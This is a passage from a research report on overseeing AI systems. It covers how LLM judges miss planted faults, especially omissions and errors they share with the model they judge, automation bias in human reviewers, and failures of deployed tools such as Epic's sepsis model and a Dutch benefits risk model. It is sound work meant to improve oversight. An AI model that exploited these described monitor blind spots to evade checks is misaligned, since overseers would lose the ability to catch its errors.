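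The advantage in speed is much larger. *Artificial Authority* describes an experiment by Croxford and colleagues in which an automated judge took 22 seconds to score a summary of a patient's records and physicians took about ten minutes. The judge's scores agreed closely with the physicians'. At those speeds, scoring the benefits agency's 2,000 summaries would take the judge about 12 hours and physicians about 333 hours.

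The ophthalmology study had one less flattering result. On completeness, the judge's kappa with the senior doctor was 0.44, below the trainee's 0.57.

### Planted errors that judges miss

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 faults in the logs of AI agents working in a simulated hospital record system. Six LLM judges examined these faulty runs and 193 correct ones. Given only an agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and couldn't tell the two apart. Given every action and the system's responses, they caught 84% of the faults on average and flagged about 6% of the correct runs.

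The results varied by type of fault. For comparison, Ghafouri also ran a rule-based program that checks each step:

| Planted fault | Caught by rules | Caught by judges, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory test | 100% | 95% |
| Order that ignores a test result | 100% | 78% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 99% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 70% | 49% |
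| All 416 faults | 71% | 84% |

A majority vote of the judges caught 87% of the faults, and adding the rules raised this to 97%. The rules' false-alarm rate is unknown, because the experiment's correct runs were ones the rules had already passed. The same researcher chose the faults and wrote the rules, which probably helped the rules catch more of them.

A judge trained on medical material missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, though the other five judges caught all nine. Of 40 wrong "safe" verdicts sampled, nine came with explanations that noted the contradiction in the record. The judges were fairly small models that anyone can download, and stronger models might do better.

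Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be real. In 10,000 runs, that means about 85 true warnings and 255 false ones.

LLM judges are particularly weak at detecting omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on 500 pairs of doctors' notes that were identical except for one planted error. (The lead author works for Composo, an AI evaluation vendor.) On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the flawed note from the sound one when the error was an addition or alteration, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact.

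Fox and colleagues say the judge misses omissions because a missing fact leaves no text to check. They got better results by making the judge list the facts in the consultation transcript and then look for each one in the note. Even so, one version caught only 25% of the omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, and another caught only 37%, with a rate of 6.2%. Fox and colleagues also cite a separate planted-error study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

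Other studies have found similar results. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), LLM judges found most of the false findings that researchers had inserted but undercounted the findings that researchers had removed. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compares LLM judges with clinicians on whether a chatbot's answers were complete. In 49% to 77% of the judges' misses, their explanations did not identify the gap that the clinician had spotted.

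The therapy notes missing from the benefits agency's summaries are an omission of this kind. Even with the complete medical files, the agency's judge could pass 96% of summaries and fail to catch most of those that leave out therapy notes.

### Errors that judges share

A judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging. Besides ordinary LLM judges, Rao and Callison-Burch tested cheaper "decision models", which return probabilities without written reasoning. They compared one decision model's most confident errors with the LLM judges' verdicts on the same work. The judges had given the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Some of these may not be real errors, since the human raters could have followed conventions that the rubric didn't state.

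*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that this overlap distorts scores. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company. Ghafouri found no such favouritism after controlling for the type of fault, so the favouritism may depend on the task.

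Using a judge from another developer may not reduce shared errors much. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, pairs of models assessed the same true and false claims, and the researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, and pairs from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another method, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%.

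Adding judges has a similar limit. The same work cites a panel of nine leading models that provided about as much independent information as two. In Ghafouri's experiment, rules written in ordinary code helped more than extra judges did.

### Planted and natural failures

Controlled tests use planted failures that somebody has already imagined, so these tests cannot measure how often a monitor misses failures that nobody has thought of.

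Planted faults can also differ from natural ones of the same type. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact survived somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. Real omissions often leave traces of the missing fact, and neither of the team's improved methods worked when a restatement of it remained. No alert limit set on the planted errors worked for notes from commercial products, so the team had to recalibrate its detectors for those notes.

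This doesn't necessarily make the published miss rates too low, since some natural failures are blatant. Some kinds of planted fault also occur naturally. Among 587 unaltered runs that had passed an automatic grader, Ghafouri's rules found nine in which an agent had correctly ordered nothing but had never looked up the test result that justified that decision.

### Should AI do most of the watching?

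The case for having AI do most of the monitoring rests largely on volume and cost. The LLM judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's main runs cost between about $2 and $20 to give roughly 5,000 verdicts. LLM judges also don't get tired, and in Ghafouri's experiment, judges given the same run twice reached the same verdict 93% of the time. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* argues that, in medicine, a jury of language models can replicate experts' fact-checking well enough to provide continuous safety monitoring.

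A common argument for human review is that someone has to validate an automated judge against something other than another automated judge. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), for example, a judge checked model-generated text for sensitive diagnoses. A person who reviewed 300 of the same cases without seeing the judge's verdicts found that it had missed no diagnoses, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong. The lack of misses is only weak evidence that the judge rarely misses diagnoses, because the sample contained just 32 real positives. A judge that misses 9% of real positives would have about a 5% chance of catching all 32.

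Many researchers use few or no human experts to validate LLM judges. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that 13 of 49 studies used none and another 21 used between one and four.

Human judgement isn't a perfect standard either. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes that researchers use as answer keys and found that every note differed materially from the consultation in at least one place. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that technology may support, but acknowledges that human overseers can miss errors and introduce new ones.

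Under either side's argument, AI can examine every output while people check a random sample of its verdicts, including the passes. The sample has to be fairly large. If the benefits agency's examiners read 100 of the 1,920 summaries that the judge passed and found no faults, about 3% of the passed summaries, or nearly 60, could still be faulty. The agency would also have to repeat the check whenever the provider changed the summarising model, because a judge that is good at catching one model's errors may make the same errors as the next model.

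## Controlled experiments on human reviewers

Having examiners reread a sample of the summaries that an LLM judge has passed is useful only if the examiners notice the faults. Researchers can test this by planting errors, as they do for monitors.

*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment that comes close to measuring whether people find what a monitor misses. Eighty students flew a simulated plane. They followed a target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marker. There were 100 such events over eight flights. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it did not announce six of the 100 events. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did.

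Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of those six events (3%), while students with it missed 2.44 (41%). By the earlier arithmetic, the students were accurate enough to be an excellent second check only when there was no first check. An organisation that tests its reviewers and its monitors separately may therefore greatly overestimate how well they will work together.

The aid also gave six instructions that contradicted the gauges or the map, and on average the students followed 3.92 of them. Automation bias covers both what Skitka calls omission errors, where someone misses a problem because the automation did not detect it, and commission errors, where someone follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

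Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. They gained more from its correct announcements than they lost from its failures. An organisation that only wants the best average result should keep the aid, but the aid is a problem for an organisation that relies on people to catch its failures.

### Why people miss what the automation misses

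One proposed cause is that people follow a recommendation to avoid the work of checking. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, add that people who share a task with a machine may feel less responsible for it, as they often do with human colleagues. Skitka's results partly fit this. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but students with the aid reported trying just as hard as those without it.

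People may also fail to check a system because they think it is more reliable than it is. But the students in Skitka's experiment relied on the aid even though they underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Telling people how reliable a system is may therefore not be enough to make them check it.

Rare errors are also easier to miss. Kupfer and colleagues note that automation bias tends to occur when a system has worked without errors for a long time. An examiner at the benefits agency who handles 20 recommendations a day would encounter a fault that affects one claim in 1,000 about once every ten weeks.

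Finally, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face a stream of permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

These causes probably combine, but they may need different remedies. For example, rest should help a tired reviewer, but it won't do much for one who has good reason to expect the system to be right.

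### Doctors with faulty advice

A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

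These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases. If the harm came entirely from the three cases with planted errors, the doctors lost an average of about 28 points on those. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of these doctors never saw the errors.

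The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, so haste is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether partly faulty advice is worse than no advice.

Experience gives some protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers were simulating it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

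| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

In both experiments the doctors could see the AI's answer before forming their own view. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors first answered questions about skin conditions, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

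In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these (65%), but this depended heavily on the citations. They kept it in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the sources supported the model's answer, and in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it.

These are small numbers, and doctors who were already unsure may have been more willing both to accept a source and to switch. Trusting the citations was also sensible, because the model was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors judged that a source supported it, and on 66% of the rest. Similarly, if summaries at the benefits agency came with page references, examiners would be right to trust a well-referenced summary most of the time, but they could also be more likely to accept the occasional bad one.

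*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports little harm from AI errors in a trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and a pathologist adopted its error and lost accuracy in 12 of those, or 10%. In other cases the pathologist may have been wrong with or without the AI, so the 10% doesn't measure how many of the model's errors the pathologists would have caught. The figure is still much more reassuring than those from the experiments with planted errors. The model made these errors itself, and some may have been obvious to a specialist.

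### Does a person improve on the AI?

An overseer could miss particular errors and still improve results on average. Gaube and colleagues define synergy as a person and an AI system together doing better than either would alone, and treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of doctors working with language models, none of which clearly showed synergy.

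*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the earliest trial, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. A 2025 trial found that doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and that they did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, doctors did better with the AI as either a first or a second opinion than with conventional resources, but again they did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

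These trials give serious reason to doubt that involving a doctor raises average accuracy. They are weaker evidence about rare, severe errors, because a doctor who prevents one disaster in 500 cases would barely change the average score.

Explaining the AI's reasoning doesn't reliably help people catch its mistakes. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

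Warning people about particular answers is a more promising approach. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had again planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9.

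In this experiment, automated monitoring improved the human check, which supports using the two together. But the task was probably easier for the three raters because a person had planted the errors in ChatGPT's answers, so there was no particular reason for other models to make the same ones. When errors arise naturally, models often share them, and the traffic light could then be green for a wrong answer.

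### Recommendations that discriminate

Medical cases usually have a correct diagnosis, but overseers in hiring and lending also have to notice when a recommendation is unfair. The largest experiment on this comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which applicant in each pair to hire or lend to.

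The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under time pressure or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

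The professionals followed the discriminatory model just as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory model it turned into a preference for men. The discriminatory model also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants.

This result occurred although the professionals often went against the models' grades. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the result to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine, rather than to automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair model partly to choose the kinds of applicant they already preferred, and most would have earned more by always following either model.

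An agency can't judge its examiners' oversight by how often they overrule the model, because they may overrule it when it is fair and follow it when it is unfair.

In follow-up interviews, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they did not say they were willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The benefits agency's examiners may need the same, because they get no sign of a mistaken refusal if the claimant never appeals.

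### Does having to answer for a decision help?

If people check less because they feel less responsible, making them answer for their decisions should help, but early experiments gave conflicting results. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Holding the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

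Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had more success with simulated flights in 2000. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people checked the automation more and made better decisions if the researchers had made them responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

Kupfer and colleagues then ran an experiment closer to the benefits agency's situation, because it used a dashboard. Their 93 participants, mostly students, acted as recruiters for two jobs. The dashboard rated ten applicants for each job, and participants had up to ten minutes to choose five. The researchers had planted three errors in the ratings for each job. Two applicants who lacked an essential qualification were rated too high, and one was rated too low because the software had not recognised an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the pages behind the main display.

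One group received basic instructions. Another group also read that similar systems make errors. The remaining participants read that European data protection law required them to check the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

In the first task, participants warned about errors opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 for those given basic instructions. Participants given the message about responsibility opened 10, which was not a significant increase, although they reported feeling more responsible. Neither message led people to choose significantly better applicants. Those warned about errors still rated their decisions higher, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7. An agency should therefore be careful about treating a reviewer's confidence as evidence that the review worked.

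The task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit, since every group chose more than four of the five best applicants on average. Checking still seemed worthwhile, because participants who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better applicants.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that accountability may work when people answer for how they reached a decision and not for how it turned out. Earlier research supports this, but in their own experiment, participants expected to explain their reasoning and this made no detectable difference.

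The result was clearer in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students searched for targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance. León, Chiou and Wilkins found in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* that accountability led people to share more resources with an AI system, though this is quite different from catching its mistakes.

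The effect of accountability also depends on whom people answer to. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that accountability can lead to worse decisions when people try to anticipate what someone else wants. An examiner who answers to a manager worried about the backlog may sign recommendations faster. If the manager asks what evidence the examiner checked, the same pressure could help the claimant.

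On balance, accountability sometimes makes people check more carefully, but the effect is too unreliable to be the main safeguard.

### Can oversight wear down the overseer?

Even an overseer who starts out skilled and careful may not stay that way. Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper is about AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out many steps with little human involvement), but much of its argument applies to other kinds of automation.

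The argument starts from the irony of automation, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and lose track of what is going on, so they are least prepared when the system fails and they have to step in. AI agents make this worse by producing more material than anyone can read while also asking for frequent approvals. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

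Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use approvals as evidence of success when they train the next version of an agent. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed plans, training will produce more such plans, even if nobody intends it, and these are even harder to oversee. This is another case of Goodhart's law, with approval as the measure and well-checked work as the goal.

Each step is plausible, but evidence that AI agents cause lasting damage is still limited. Some of it is programmers' own accounts of losing concentration. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but this does not show that they became worse at catching errors.

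Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session or a few hours, so they couldn't detect a gradual loss of skill either. To measure that loss, researchers would have to test people without AI before and after months of using it, and compare them with similar people who never used it. A 2025 study of colonoscopies is part of the evidence on skill loss among doctors, but it was observational, so changes in patients or working conditions could explain some of the difference.

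One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while it is still working. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt, because agents are improving so quickly. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but not to rule it out.

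Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but don't accept the further objection that these will solve the problem. They point out that people have to be alert enough to use them and that explanations can create unwarranted trust. The results on citations and visual explanations support their view.

Their proposed remedies fall into two broad groups. Some keep people engaged during a decision:

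- They record their own view before seeing the AI's.
- They answer a question at high-stakes moments, such as what evidence would change their mind.
- They have to verify an action explicitly before an agent can take it.

Other measures protect attention and skill over a longer period. Reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, take breaks and rotate between tasks. Managers remove targets that reward fast approval and don't assign oversight to anyone who benefits from approval. They can also plant known errors, called canaries, and give reviewers who miss one a rest or more training.

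Mitchell and colleagues draw these remedies from earlier research but don't test them together, and the experiments give individual remedies mixed support. Recording an answer first did not stop the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study from giving up correct answers when a citation seemed to support the AI. In a second experiment, Skitka found that neither telling students they must verify the aid's instructions nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction significantly reduced errors. Teaching students about omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not reduce errors on events that the aid failed to announce.

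Canaries are useful because they measure whether an overseer is still catching errors. They are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and examiners might learn to look for little besides the canaries.

### What carries over to a periodic review

None of these experiments asked a team to examine a whole AI system over days or weeks and then decide whether to keep it. Nearly all tested oversight of individual cases, so their miss rates don't apply directly to a periodic review, although some of the causes of those misses still apply.

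The increase in omission errors is probably the result that carries over best. A dashboard without alerts is a lot like Skitka's aid when it failed to announce an event. Reviewers who begin with the dashboard may look less closely at whatever it shows as normal, even if they know it misses things. They can reduce this risk by reading a sample of claims before they see the measurements. They can also avoid many commission errors by deciding those claims without seeing the model's recommendations, as the agency's senior examiners already do.

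Rare errors are less of an obstacle, because reviewers can choose what to read. If 7% of recommendations are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain about seven errors. A sample of 100 successful appeals will contain many more, but it will leave out people who never appealed, so reviewers need both samples. Faults that an examiner sees once every ten weeks may then appear several times in an afternoon.

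Reviewers can also see patterns that are invisible in single cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, which often uses data collected over days or weeks to prevent future harm. In the hiring and lending experiment, a professional who saw 12 pairs of applicants could hardly have noticed a slight shift towards men. The researchers found it by combining more than 5,000 choices made with the discriminatory model. A periodic review could combine examiners' decisions in the same way, which would detect bias in the examiners as well as in the model.

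Giving reviewers more time should help, but it isn't enough. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which small groups oversaw an AI system that graded students' answers. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were more positive about approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases. A periodic review would allow more time for each answer, but the doctors in the ChatGPT trial had over 12 minutes per case and still made mistakes.

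These studies offer little evidence that working with colleagues makes reviewers more accurate. Participants in the workshops wanted to discuss their work with other overseers, but that doesn't show that discussion would have improved their accuracy. Skitka's second experiment, the closest of these studies to a test of a panel, compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the individuals. Skitka also cites research in which people spotting brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone, apparently because each person made less effort.

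A review panel might do better than the student pairs. Both students in each pair were working through 75 multiplication problems while watching the same display. Panel members could examine different evidence, or judge the same claims separately before comparing answers. Either approach would make their errors more independent, although these experiments tested neither.

Accountability could help or harm a panel, depending on who receives its findings. Reviewers who report to the official who bought the system may sense that the official wants good news. Having to show which claims they read and why they reached their conclusions will at least make it harder for them to approve the system without examining it.

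Loss of skill affects periodic review as much as case-level oversight, and giving reviewers more time does little to solve it. To notice that a summary leaves out something important, a reviewer has to know what evidence could have supported the claim. If examiners spend years mainly signing recommendations, the agency will eventually have few senior examiners who learned to decide claims unaided. The 400 claims they re-decide each month would then be a less reliable standard for measuring the error rate on the dashboard.

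## How failures were found in deployed systems

Experiments with planted errors can measure what reviewers miss, but they can't show who first notices when a system in daily use goes wrong, or what happens next. Five deployed systems are documented in enough detail to show this: a risk score on a child-abuse hotline, a hospital alarm, a risk model for childcare benefits and two chatbots. Most uses of a chatbot fall outside the US definition of high-impact AI, but the two chatbots are included because OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually frank accounts of what went wrong with them. A benefits agency whose summarising software runs on such a model would also inherit its faults.

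### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

In at least one agency, staff who had learned their job before the software arrived resisted its wrong recommendations. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect a social worker should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what the screeners did when a technical fault made some scores wrong.

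Software calculated the scores from government records about the people in each report. For each child, one model estimated the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home, and another estimated the chance of a further report. The screener saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. If a removal score reached 18, the screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop the report.

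Some of the database queries that fetched records during a call wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history of contact with child welfare could appear to have none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores from the correct records and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen. Most were the same or close, but some were far off.

Screeners coped well with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those with a higher correct score for investigation, and around 30% of the others. When the correct removal score was at least 18, they sent reports for investigation about as often whatever the displayed score, even if it was more than 12 points too low. Social workers' later decisions suggest that the screeners had good reasons for their choices. Among investigated reports with a displayed score from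 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score and for 15% of the others.

Screeners did less well with scores that were too high, and mostly treated them like correct ones unless the score was in the top band. Some reports were wrongly labelled as needing a supervisor's approval to drop. Screeners investigated 57% of these, compared with 66% of all reports with that label. That 57% isn't clearly too high, because the county investigated about 45% of reports overall, and some of the mislabelled ones may have had correct scores just below the cutoff for that label.

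These results are much better than most from the automation bias experiments, probably because of the screeners' working conditions. The screeners heard the call themselves and could look up the original records, where the information was correct. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. An examiner at the hypothetical benefits agency who reads only the summary doesn't see the original information, and one who is also new has no experience of making these decisions without the tool.

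The screeners compensated for the fault without finding it. When an alarming call came with a low score, they had reason to ignore the score but no reason to suspect a database query. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, though they might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

A dashboard might have missed the error too. The share of reports investigated was about 45% both before and after launch, probably because the county investigates as many as its staff can handle. The right automated check would have been a nightly program that recalculates the inputs and compares them with those the model used, which is roughly what the researchers did afterwards. Software was better suited to finding the cause, although people limited the harm.

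### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and treatment works best when it starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

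Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many sepsis alerts soon after COVID-19 patients began to arrive, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that alert counts supported the nurses' complaints. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

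An automated monitor with a 12% limit on the average share might have raised the alarm about a week before anyone acted. The share had already reached 15% in the third week after the first case, and Michigan paused its alerts in the fourth. The monitor couldn't have shown that the alerts were wrong, though. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of them may have needed an alert. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the alerts' accuracy in this study.

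Several of the same researchers measured the model's accuracy in a separate 2021 study of 38,455 pre-pandemic hospital stays at Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model gave no alert in 1,709 of those (67%). It gave an alert in 6,971 stays, but the patient had sepsis in only 843 of them (12%). Of those 843 patients, 660 received antibiotics in time. The model's best chance to improve care was with the other 183, about one in every 38 stays it flagged.

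Epic and the University of Michigan researchers had measured different things, as Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from hospital bills and counted it as starting when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or tests. The researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

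An AI tool for early sepsis detection used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the patient's score goes up, and billing records later show that the patient had sepsis. The score looks accurate, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before it rose. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study that used only data from before patients with sepsis received treatment or tests. The study found that the model did no better than chance.

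Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the 2021 study. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition he considered less useful to hospitals and patients.

People found this failure by measuring again. They asked what an early warning is for and chose a definition of success that matched. A dashboard built on Epic's definition could have shown a good AUC for years. Once the researchers had chosen a better definition, a program could have applied it every night.

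Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. False alarms remained common. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of patients with sepsis, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had the condition.

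More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025. All four health systems in the 2026 study had relied on it for live alerts until they installed the new one, and the data from Michigan's new version begin in November 2024. Michigan must therefore have switched the old alerts back on after the 2020 pause and kept them for more than three years after its own researchers published their results, so the study alone didn't get the model replaced. The hospital may have thought a weak alert was better than none.

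### A benefits model that used nationality

The benefits office of the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to find childcare benefit applications likely to contain mistakes. Each month the model scored every application on dozens of indicators, and staff then checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand. From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection regulator, reported these facts in *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), its decision to fine the finance minister, who is legally responsible for the tax authority.

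By design, staff checked every case the model picked. But they saw only those applications, and they could not tell from any single one that a Dutch applicant in the same circumstances would have been less likely to be picked.

The office had added the indicator itself, based on earlier inspections, so anyone who read the list of indicators could have seen it without calculating a subgroup rate. Such a rate might also have revealed the difference, if someone had compared the share of foreign applicants among those listed with their share of all applicants.

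The regulator concluded that the office's use of nationality was unnecessary and discriminatory, and therefore unlawful. Foreign nationals who live lawfully in the Netherlands can claim childcare benefit, so nationality alone doesn't determine who is entitled to it. The regulator pointed out that the office could instead have used an indicator for lawful residence, which would have covered Dutch citizens, EU citizens registered with a Dutch municipality, and other foreigners with a valid permit. Even a high accuracy score would not have shown that using nationality was lawful, because the objection did not depend on whether nationality predicted mistakes.

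In April 2017 the regulator received a warning that the office might be processing applicants' second nationalities. That July, the head of the tax authority replied that the office held no such data on Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office said that the statement about the data was incorrect and the one about selection was incomplete. By then the office had removed the nationality indicator.

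The regulator reported its findings in July 2020 and imposed fines totalling €2.75 million in November 2021. Of this, €1 million was for the risk model, and the rest was for storing second nationalities and using nationality in searches for organised fraud. The minister accepted the findings.

Staff checked 100 applications a month, or about 3,100 in total, while the indicator was in use. That was few compared with the 543,000 to 634,000 households that received the benefit each year, but a wrong accusation could be ruinous. In the wider childcare-benefits scandal, some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. According to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024), a parliamentary inquiry found that algorithms played a key part in the scandal, which brought down the Dutch government in 2021. In its annual report for 2023, the regulator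 concluded that "very little has changed" since the inquiry.

The problem was easier to notice than to confirm. A review panel that asked the right question in July 2017 would have cleared the model if it had believed the answer. The regulator eventually got further because it could demand records. It had to use that power in September 2019, after the tax authority had failed to answer a request despite three extensions. Reviewers without such powers need another way to check what an organisation tells them, such as direct access to the model's list of inputs.

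### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

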